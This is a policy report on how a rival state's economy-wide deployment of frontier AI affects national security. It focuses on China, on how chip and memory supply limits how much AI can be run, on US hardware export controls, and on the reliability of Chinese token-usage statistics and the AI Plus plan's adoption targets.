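# Frontier AI across a rival state's economy: effects on national security and the case for hardware controls

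## What economy-wide deployment means and why rival governments watch it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means putting a trained model to work for users, firms or agencies. When a country deploys frontier AI across its whole economy, its factories, hospitals, ministries and army staffs use these models in their daily work. To the country's rivals, this widespread use may matter more than whether it has one excellent model in a laboratory. American officials and analysts have focused mostly on China when studying such deployment, and since 2025 it has been a large part of their debate over which AI chips Chinese companies should be able to buy or rent.

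### Having a model and running it

Training is the one-off computation that produces a model. The developer runs a very large amount of text through a cluster of chips and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts the text well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips over 55 days, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. The text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, the units, usually parts of words, in which developers measure a model's input and output. The result was a file of parameters that the company could copy as often as it liked.

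Each use of a finished model requires computation, called inference, even if the model was copied. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day at the end of February 2025. Serving V3 and its reasoning-focused successor R1 took an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, or about 1,800 chips. Users sent 608 billion tokens. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the day cost about $87,000.

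Training V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours, and serving users at the February level took about 43,500 chip-hours a day. At that rate, serving uses as much chip time in roughly 62 days as training did, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Spreading a model through an economy multiplies the chip time needed for serving without adding to the training time. If a factory uses the model to read maintenance logs, a ministry uses it to draft replies to petitions and an army unit uses it to summarise reports, each needs its own share of chips while the model is running.

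Counting only one training run somewhat understates the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI computing, found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at all three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese firms Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments. Inference, or running models for users, still takes a large share of total computing at the largest developers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and all research and training combined.

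The same chips can be used to serve users and to develop new models. DeepSeek ran inference on all its machines during the daytime peak and moved some of them to research and training at night, when fewer people were using the service. A company short of chips therefore has to divide them between the two uses, and a government that withholds chips cannot easily control which use will suffer.

### What the hardware does

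An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Compute is the total processing capacity available for AI, which depends on the number and quality of the chips. Analysts often express it as the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

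A chip's usefulness for deployment depends on its memory as well as its raw processing speed. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, often determines how quickly the chip can serve users. A model can take in all the tokens of a question at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip must fetch a stored record of everything that came before. On long texts, the processor spends much of its time waiting for that record. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20*, an essay from early 2025, that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

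A chip that is a poor choice for training a frontier model can still be a good one for running it, which complicates the design of chip limits. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with American limits on processing performance. Yet the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory that moves 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes a second for the more powerful H100. Somala reported that the H20 produced up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 on some inference work.

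Software also affects how much work a given stock of chips can do. DeepSeek's larger 2026 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when the model handles a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and its stored record of the text is 10% as large. Savings of this size help a deployer as much as a large delivery of chips would. They do not necessarily end a shortage, because use also grows. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), worldwide demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than the capacity to produce them.

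V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek has published its parameters and anyone with chips can run it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that an open-source software project already lists support for V4-Pro on several Huawei Ascend systems. A provincial government in China and a start-up in California can both obtain the model within hours for almost nothing, but they differ in how many chips they can use to run it.

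### Why the difference matters between states

Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at a RAND Corporation policy centre, compared countries that build AI to manufacturers in the 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but cannot make it in volume, spread its fixed costs or try out many new lines at once. Similarly, a country with less compute can gather enough for one competitive model and still be unable to run the model widely. Heim suggested thinking of each running AI system as a remote employee, with the number of employees depending on the available compute. Heim estimated that the United States has about ten times China's compute, which would let it employ about ten times as many.

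Compute alone is a poor basis for forecasting the number of AI employees. It limits how much AI an economy can run, but firms still have to find work for that AI, and the limit changes with efficiency. Somala calculated that a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware would run twice as much inference if it got thirty times as much out of each chip. The arithmetic is correct, but an efficiency gap like that between China and the United States seems doubtful, since DeepSeek published its main methods and American companies can use them too. An advantage in chips is harder to copy than one in published software, so Heim's conclusion probably holds in a weaker form, in which it is fairly clear which country would be ahead but uncertain by how much.

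Running a model and improving it have also become harder to separate. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash achieves results comparable to the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it can use more tokens to think. Developers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next model. A country with plenty of inference capacity can get more out of the models it has, and perhaps develop better ones sooner.

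Governments see three channels through which a rival's deployment could affect their own security: economic strength, military and cyber capability, and surveillance.

The economic channel is the broadest and the slowest. Heim argued that AI systems strengthen the underlying factors of national power by raising productivity and speeding up innovation. A richer rival with better industry can afford more of everything, including weapons. This concern covers entirely peaceful uses, such as drug discovery and lorry routing, which makes it the hardest to turn into policy.

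The military channel is more direct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, described it in an October 2022 rule (BIS, 2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up decisions, planning and logistics in its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Cyber operations are also part of this channel and may gain especially from scale, since an attacker who can run a thousand copies of a capable model can examine a thousand networks at the same time.

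Using AI for surveillance almost always means deploying it at length, because a system that watches cameras or reads messages has to run around the clock. In the same rule, BIS objected that China was using AI tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their rights. The danger to other countries is less obvious than the danger to the people being watched. BIS presented the surveillance as both a human rights issue and an intelligence collection issue, and only intelligence collection threatens other states directly.

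### How deployment became a policy question

Policymakers have to ask both whether hardware controls can limit how much AI a rival runs and whether a government should try, given that the controls would mostly slow down ordinary civilian work. These questions are separate because a control might work and still be unwise.

Hardware controls are government limits on the sale, transfer or rental of AI chips, their memory or the machines that make them. Rental matters because a company that may not import AI chips can use them in a third country instead, which is called offshore access. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to such arrangements (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The US government has also tried separate limits on models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes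 a government letter that required Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

When the United States imposed its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, officials presented them as a security measure rather than a brake on China's economy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Gregory Allen argues in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the rule covered civilian companies largely because American officials could not tell them apart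 from the military. Resellers had been passing chips to the PLA despite an earlier ban on military sales, and military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and research for military purposes, had obscured who was buying for whom.

Many analysts thought the controls were also meant to stop China from training frontier models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes them as an effort to deny American adversaries the chips for massive training runs, on the premise that larger runs would produce better models. BIS put more emphasis on military and police uses when it explained the controls, so the focus on training is partly an after-the-fact interpretation. Weeks before the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had stated a wider aim, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". *The Illusion of Controls* (2023),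 from the Center for a New American Security, treated this as a major change of strategy.

Judging the hardware controls by their effect on training became harder to defend in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to *LLMs4All*, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to train. If the controls were meant to prevent a Chinese model that good, they had failed. Several of their supporters answered that deployment was the better test. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from February 2025, argued that China still faced "stubborn compute bottlenecks" in running AI at scale. Somala divided the competition into innovation, which means making better models, and diffusion, which means spreading the technology through firms, agencies and households. Somala wanted Washington to ban the H20 because the chip served both.

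The cost of serving users does not depend on anyone's motives for pointing it out, even if a sceptic could say, with some justification, that the argument for the 2022 rule has changed. Few people had defended the rule as a way to ration inference.

By December 2026 the two sides in Washington disagreed about more than efficiency. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls on one side. They expect AI to take over building its successors soon, and they want to use the American lead in compute before it shrinks. The paper places Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, on the other side, along with others who think tighter limits would push China towards self-reliance and give up the leverage that comes from selling to it.

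### Why China, and how it looks from Beijing

This report uses China as its main example because it has strong models, a policy of spreading them and long exposure to hardware controls. In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. DeepSeek estimated its own lag in reasoning at three to six months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag for open-weight models in general at about four months. Heim's forecast that China would catch up in 2025 was therefore a little too strong, though a lag of months is small given a tenfold difference in compute.

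As Chan told the committee, Chinese policymakers aim less to reach human-level general intelligence than to put AI to work across industry and public services, which is the purpose of the national AI Plus plan. Some Chinese commentators draw the same distinction as Heim and find it reassuring. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst interviewed by Tao, thought the gap between the two countries' best models could last for quite some time, but that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap enough for wide use.

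Beijing has good reason to ask the same questions about American deployment, and a Chinese planner applying Heim's reasoning could conclude that it is more worrying than China's. The United States has more compute, and its armed forces began adopting AI early. Project Maven, a Defense Department effort to speed up that adoption, was under way in 2017 and almost immediately needed large numbers of AI chips. Its budget later passed $250 million a year, according to CSIS, with a significant share spent on computing infrastructure.

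The planner would have fewer ways to act on that conclusion, since American companies design the leading chips, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90% of world sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing has so far publicly objected on other grounds. When BIS restricted offshore access in November 2026, China's commerce ministry complained of interference in normal trade and disruption to the semiconductor supply chain, as Tao reported.

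## How the supply of chips limits the amount of AI an economy can run

Planners in the United States and China who are worried about the other country want to know how many AI systems it can run at once. Its supply of chips sets an upper limit on that number because of how chips process user requests.

### Reading the request and writing the answer

A chip handles a request in two phases. In the reading phase, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, and stores a record of the text, called the key-value cache. In the writing phase, called decode, it fetches the model's parameters and the cache from memory for each new token of the answer but does little arithmetic with them. Processing speed therefore limits reading, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, limits writing. *A Systematic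 Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirmed this split by measurement.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the compute and memory limits for a small model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so at 312 trillion operations a second the processor could in principle produce on the order of 10,000 tokens a second. But to generate each token for a single user, the chip must also read every parameter from memory. The parameters fill 14 gigabytes and the memory moves 2,039 gigabytes a second, so that user gets at most about 145 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

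Operators recover the idle capacity by batching, which means writing answers for many users together. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce one token for each user in the batch. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory moves 576 terabytes a second, so under ideal conditions one pass takes 0.87 milliseconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 0.87 seconds. Each further user adds only about half a millisecond, so the rack would write 1,000 tokens each for 870 users in about 1.3 seconds. Beyond that point the processor, which also has to read new requests, becomes the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. After fitting these calculations to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated the rack's practical output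 at 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip.

Memory also limits the size of a batch, because every user needs a separate cache. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that on a model with 32 billion parameters, 512 users with texts of 1,024 tokens each need about 133 gigabytes of cache, more than an H100 holds. The chip must also read each user's cache separately, whereas it can read the parameters once for the whole batch. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth limits the reading of caches at any batch size.

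### Why a poor training chip can be a good serving chip

Training resembles the reading phase because the whole text is available in advance, so the chip can process it in parallel and arithmetic speed matters most. A chip with a slow processor and good memory therefore loses a lot of speed in training and much less in writing answers. The H20 is an extreme case. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Heim and Ashley Lin, RAND, 2025) reports that the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance, although the H20's memory is faster.

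Huawei's Ascend 910C has a similar profile. Heim thought a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of them to match a training cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. Yet *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that each 910C generated 2,400 tokens a second when answering with a DeepSeek model, with each user receiving 20 tokens a second. DeepSeek's own H800s produced about 1,850 per chip at roughly the same speed per user, according to company figures in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The comparison somewhat favours Huawei, because its figure comes from a test at maximum load, while DeepSeek's is a day's average on real traffic.

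Older chips also stay useful longer for serving models than for training them. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the processing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every year and a half, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Somala reasoned from the same imbalance that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance.

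That now looks too optimistic for the largest models. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested both chips running DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user. Counting input and output together, the H200 handled 982 tokens a second (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*) and the H100 handled 74 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*). R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, and a standard machine with eight H100s holds 640, so the operator has to split the model across machines. This probably explains much of the gap, though SemiAnalysis also tried fewer set-ups on the H100.

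The drop is even steeper with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. On a test that replays real coding sessions with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Nvidia reports that each of its GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 only 1.4. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, warns that Nvidia tuned the GB300 system while the firm configured the H200 itself, so better tuning might close part of the gap. Still, a forty-fold difference is far from 60–70%. An old or weak chip runs a model well if it has enough memory for the model and its users' caches, but very badly otherwise.

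### From chips to AI workers

Four quantities turn a stock of chips into a number of AI workers:

**AI workers running at once = chips × share of time used × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second each worker needs**

Take 100,000 H200s serving R1. In tests that ran until May 2026, SemiAnalysis measured 1,388 tokens a second per chip when each user received 30. Every test request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so only a ninth of the total, about 154 tokens a second, was output. Suppose the chips are busy half the time, since demand rises and falls over the day, and that each worker writes 30 tokens a second while working. Then:

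100,000 × 0.5 × 154 ÷ 30 ≈ 257,000 workers

The last term is by far the least certain. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways when it calculated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in 2025. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which is about 240,000 tokens, or 8.3 a second. The second uses the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. This was between 100,000 and a million, or 28–278 tokens a second. With these values, the same 100,000 chips support from 28,000 to 925,000 digital workers.

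Published totals have the same weakness. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal site 01.me, estimated 6.8 million for the whole world, partly because it assumed that each worker needs about 100 tokens a second. In both estimates, a "worker" can do only the tasks that current AI can do, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees.

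Running continuously at 1,000 tokens a second each, 100,000 chips would produce about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was generating around 19 trillion a day in 2025, so a stock of this size is large even by the standards of the biggest companies. But if the 1,000 tokens include input in the proportions SemiAnalysis used, less than a trillion of the daily total is output.

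The formula is more useful for comparing two countries than for counting workers in one. If both countries run similar models on similar tasks, the uncertain last term is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. The ratio then depends only on how many chips each country has and how well it uses them.

### One flagship model, few AI employees

Heim's 2025 argument is essentially about that ratio. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. To train the same model, a country with 100,000 such chips would need about 2% of them, and a country with 10,000 would need about 20%. But the number of workers in the formula is proportional to the number of chips, so however good the model is, the second country can run only a tenth as many copies, which is the point of Heim's factory comparison.

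In an interview in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim also described how a chip shortage might worsen over time. A company short of chips might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million. It would then collect less data and earn less revenue, leaving it less money to buy more chips. Heim thought controls would eventually affect training as well. If developers come to need hundreds of thousands of chips for one training run, a shortage will affect their flagship models too.

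The supply of chips limits deployment only if demand is high enough to reach that limit, and in early 2025 it was doubtful that China's was. Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, pointed out in the same interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. Either China had enough chips or its companies had too little use for them, so the supply of chips was not limiting deployment.

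Better evidence of a shortage comes from April 2026. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it told customers that the price would fall significantly once its computing capacity expanded later in the year, according to Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave*. A developer with spare chips would have little reason to say that. But DeepSeek cut its prices by 75% before the month was over (FundaAI, 2026), so the original price cannot have reflected scarcity alone.

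### Getting more work out of each chip

Chinese developers can make up for a shortage of chips by producing more tokens per chip or by using smaller models that work equally well.

In a mixture-of-experts design, the developer divides most of the model's parameters into many groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters at a time, which saves a great deal of arithmetic but much less memory, because the operator still has to store every expert. A large batch of users' requests will use nearly all the experts, so the design works best on large groups of well-connected chips.

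*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how far DeepSeek had taken these savings by September. The model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Before its final training stages, it roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, while the model in the *PipeMax* example needs about 250,000, nearly 300 times as much. Smaller caches matter especially to a country that cannot buy enough high-bandwidth memory. However, DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

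Prices have fallen along with costs. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged 55 cents for R1 to read a million new tokens. In April 2026 it charged one yuan, about 14 cents, for V4-Flash, a newer and stronger model.

Software improvements can raise output on chips that an operator already owns. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* lists a 110-fold increase in throughput on an AMD chip in the 26 days after V4-Pro came out, but it started from 20 tokens a second, when the software barely worked on that chip. A well-run operator can probably expect something closer to the gain on Nvidia B200s running R1, where a new version of the serving software raised throughput from 508 to 907 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, raises total throughput by another 1.6 to 2 times.

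American companies can copy all these methods, which is why Somala's thirtyfold Chinese advantage looked doubtful. Lin and Heim add in RAND's commentary that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that American companies can apply each gain to far more chips than Chinese companies can. Somala had anticipated this objection, arguing that Chinese developers might stop publishing their best methods, but DeepSeek was still publishing in September 2026.

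### Agents and long reasoning use up the savings

Longer reasoning uses up part of the saving. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now reasons for ten, during which other users cannot use its share of the chip. Agents also use up some of the saving because they process long inputs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed coding sessions on DeepSeek's V4-Pro and found that the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. The average request on a large model marketplace, which Epoch AI used as a guide to ordinary traffic, had about 6,000 tokens of input.

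Long inputs sharply reduce the number of tokens a fixed stock of chips can generate. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in response to inputs of 128,000. This probably overstates the effect for agents, since Epoch AI treated every request as new and agents mostly resend the same text. Epoch AI also found that world capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year and the number of tokens processed about tenfold.

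Efficiency gains can replace chips for a fixed set of tasks. A factory that summarises its maintenance logs to last year's standard needs fewer chips every year. But if both countries use the freed capacity for longer reasoning and more agents, the ratio between the amounts of AI they can run moves back towards the ratio between their chip supplies.

### What a tenfold gap means for deployment

Suppose one side has a million H200s and the other has 100,000, with the same workload as in the earlier example. The table shows the result if the side with fewer chips gets more out of each one than its rival does.

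| Poorer side's efficiency advantage | Richer side's workers | Poorer side's workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 million | 257,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 times | 2.57 million | 514,000 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 times | 2.57 million | 1.29 million | 2 to 1 |
| 10 times | 2.57 million | 2.57 million | 1 to 1 |

Greater efficiency helps the poorer side catch up only to the extent that the richer side doesn't match it. If the poorer side becomes ten times more efficient and the richer side becomes five times more efficient by copying it, the poorer side has only a twofold advantage in efficiency, and the ratio between them falls from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1.

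Lin and Heim's rate of progress gives a rough idea of how hard each row is to reach. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a twofold advantage equals a lead of eight months, a fivefold advantage about 19 months and a tenfold advantage about 27 months. Their figure covers algorithms in general, and serving costs may fall faster or slower. China could conceivably hold an eight-month lead in serving methods for a while, but a lead of more than two years is hard to believe when the best Chinese models trail the American ones and Chinese developers publish how their models work.

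The richer side's chips are also improving. On a standard test with R1, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips each produced about 16,400 tokens a second, compared with about 9,400 for its GB300s. If only one side can buy the new chips, its lead in capacity will grow even if its lead in the number of chips stays the same.

The side with fewer chips can also get more work from each one by accepting slower or simpler service. In SemiAnalysis' tests, an H200 handled 249 tokens a second when each user received 100 a second, and 1,388 when each received 30. A ministry that sorts its archives overnight can accept the slower speed and get more than five times as much from each chip. It can also use a smaller model. At release, DeepSeek charged 2 yuan per million output tokens for the smaller V4-Flash and 24 for V4-Pro. The side with more chips can do the same, but has less need to.

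A country with a tenth of its rival's chips can probably still cover much routine work, such as summaries, translation and form-filling. The shortage first affects demanding uses, where many agents run for hours on the largest models while someone waits for the result. For these uses, the rival seems more likely to run 5 to 10 times as much AI than to run the same amount, provided it has enough demand to use its chips.

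### Why token counts mislead

Tokens differ enormously in how much computing they take, so comparing how many tokens each country processes is no substitute for this arithmetic.

Much of the difference comes from caching. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei's cloud divides the stored record of a text into blocks of 128–512 tokens and labels each block with a value calculated from its contents. When a new request begins with the same text, the system retrieves those blocks and the chips process only the new text. DeepSeek reported in February 2025 that 56% of its input came from such a cache. According to FundaAI, the share has passed 95% in agent work with V4. After the April price cuts, DeepSeek charged 120 times as much for new input as for cached input.

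If 95% of the median request in *AgentX* comes from the cache, the chips have to read about 4,400 new tokens and write 413, but a simple count gives more than 88,000. Cached tokens take up memory and the chip still has to use them as it writes, but the count overstates the new work about eighteen-fold. Including cached tokens in the count is how vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, could report up to 130,000 tokens a second per chip on V4-Pro, a far larger model than R1.

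Model size also distorts the token count. Nvidia reports 60,000 tokens a second from one B200 on gpt-oss, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the slightly newer B300 reached at most 15,868 on the larger R1, even counting input tokens. Without adding chips, a country could raise its total several times over by moving its users to smaller models, though the answers could well be worse.

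Counting how many agents a stock of chips can run, at a stated speed and on a named model, avoids most of these problems, but nobody publishes such a figure for a whole country. Epoch AI could not tell whether small or large models accounted for the worldwide growth in tokens, and it is also unclear which of them account for China's token volume.

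## How far AI has spread through China's economy

Chinese officials publish token totals, adoption rates and data-centre capacity, and the government has set national adoption targets. The figures leave little doubt that Chinese companies and consumers use far more AI than they did two years ago. They show much less clearly how deeply factories, offices and ministries have built AI into their work.

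### The AI Plus plan

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025 as instructions to every province and ministry. The plan covers six broad fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Under industry, the State Council wants AI in every phase from design to operation, and intelligent machinery and drones on farms. Under livelihoods, the plan includes virtual teachers and assisted diagnosis. Under governance, it covers work ranging from official paperwork to disaster prevention and public security.

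The target is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", a goal with no numerical measure.

To spread AI through the economy, the State Council wants government funding and procurement to support it, and national pilot bases where an industry can try out applications on shared platforms. Open models make adoption cheaper, and the council also encourages universities to give course credit for contributions to open-source projects.

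The plan also calls for cheap and widely available computing. Some Chinese cities give firms vouchers that cover part of the bill for renting chips, though the plan's passage on computing does not mention them. In 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on cutting computing costs for small firms, and the three big telecom operators began selling tokens by subscription, according to a Korean-language report from the state news agency Xinhua, *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). One customer in Beijing paid about 60 yuan (roughly eight dollars) a month for an AI agent and 50 million tokens.

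Such a document states the leadership's priorities and is not a law with a budget, though American readers may take it for one. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "call-and-response" in which the leadership announces a priority and local officials who visibly act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors then follow the subsidies. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a district police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people. Sheehan thinks many such projects were individually wasteful but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry's development.

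### What "penetration" can mean

The State Council did not define what the 70% and 90% are percentages of, so a local official could truthfully report very different figures for the same amount of AI use. If every firm in a city has 100 employees and one person in each firm uses an AI agent once a month, then 100% of firms have adopted agents, 1% of employees have, and the share of working time that involves an agent is close to zero.

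Counting devices makes the target even easier to meet. The plan's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, household appliances and wearables. People replace their phones every few years, and manufacturers build AI assistants into the new ones, so ordinary replacement could push a measure based on devices past 70% even if no firm changed how it operates.

The State Council's 90% penetration target covers devices and agents. It cannot mean that AI will do 90% of China's work or that 90% of output will depend on it, though some Western accounts come close to that reading. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025), a sceptical commentary for Carnegie, describes the target as deploying applications across 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy, which is a stronger and more definite aim than the State Council's.

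Sheehan argues that the exact targets matter little for carrying out the plan, because they are meant to send a signal. That seems right, so other governments will learn almost nothing if Beijing announces in 2027 that it has passed 70%.

### Did token use more than triple in three months?

Measured use is a better guide than the targets, though the measurements also have problems. The National Data Administration, the government's data agency, has published the longest series. Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reported that the agency's director, Liu Liehong, put average daily use at over 140 trillion tokens in March 2026. In August, TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put the June figure at more than 500 trillion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute,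 published a similar number in October, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026), a news report on the institute's monitoring of AI services.

| Date | Average tokens a day | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | Data agency |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | Data agency |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | Data agency |
| June 2026 | About 500 trillion | CAICT |

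Use grew by 40% in the three months before March. Taken at face value, the last two rows show that it grew by more than 250% in the next three. Officials do not seem to have explained the jump, but a change in how use is counted probably accounts for part of it.

Figures from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao models, provide one check on the national totals. ByteDance's daily token use passed 100 trillion in March, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), and in April it announced 120 trillion. If the national total was 140 trillion, the rest of the industry was using between 20 and 40 trillion. By June ByteDance had reached 180 trillion, which leaves 320 trillion of the new national total for the rest. Use outside ByteDance would have had to grow eightfold to sixteenfold in three months. MiniMax, one of the fastest-growing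 Chinese developers, grew twentyfold in six months, or about four and a half times every three months.

The CAICT figures also start from a higher baseline than the data agency's. The institute described June's 500 trillion as nearly four times the December 2025 level, which implies at least 125 trillion in December. The data agency counted 100 trillion for that month, so the two bodies were apparently not counting the same things.

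According to 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a Chinese business site's analysis of the statistics, broad and narrow definitions can give token counts for the same company that differ almost fourfold. That difference is about as large as the whole jump. The official total for 2025 has a similar weakness. According to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), the total was 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or about 58 trillion a day. In the same survey, daily use rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion during the year. Steady exponential growth between those points would give an average of only about 21 trillion a day. Use may have leapt early in the year, after DeepSeek released R1, or the annual total may include more than the daily figures do.

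Daily use most likely grew roughly fourfold between December and June, and the March figure probably came from a narrower count. ByteDance's numbers fit this. Its daily use had risen by over 60% in the two months before it passed 100 trillion, so it stood at about 60 trillion in late January and tripled in the five months to June. Growth was still very fast, but much of the apparent surge from 140 trillion in March to 500 trillion in June may come from the difference in counting.

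Even an accurate token count is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is about 360,000 for each of China's 1.4 billion people, more than the 240,000 that Epoch AI used as a rough equivalent of a full working day's thinking, yet AI has clearly not doubled China's workforce. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, names AI-generated video as the main driver of ByteDance's volume, and one video can take tens of millions of tokens.

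### Comparing China with the United States

American token figures come from individual companies, so the closest like-for-like comparison is between firms. On a broad count that includes a company's own products, ByteDance processed 180 trillion tokens a day and Google 107 trillion. OpenAI had also passed 100 trillion by March 2026. On a narrow count of what outside developers buy, Google's Gemini handled about 14 trillion a day at the end of 2025 and OpenAI 8.6 trillion in October 2025. Comparing either narrow figure with China's national total, which includes consumer products, makes American use look misleadingly small.

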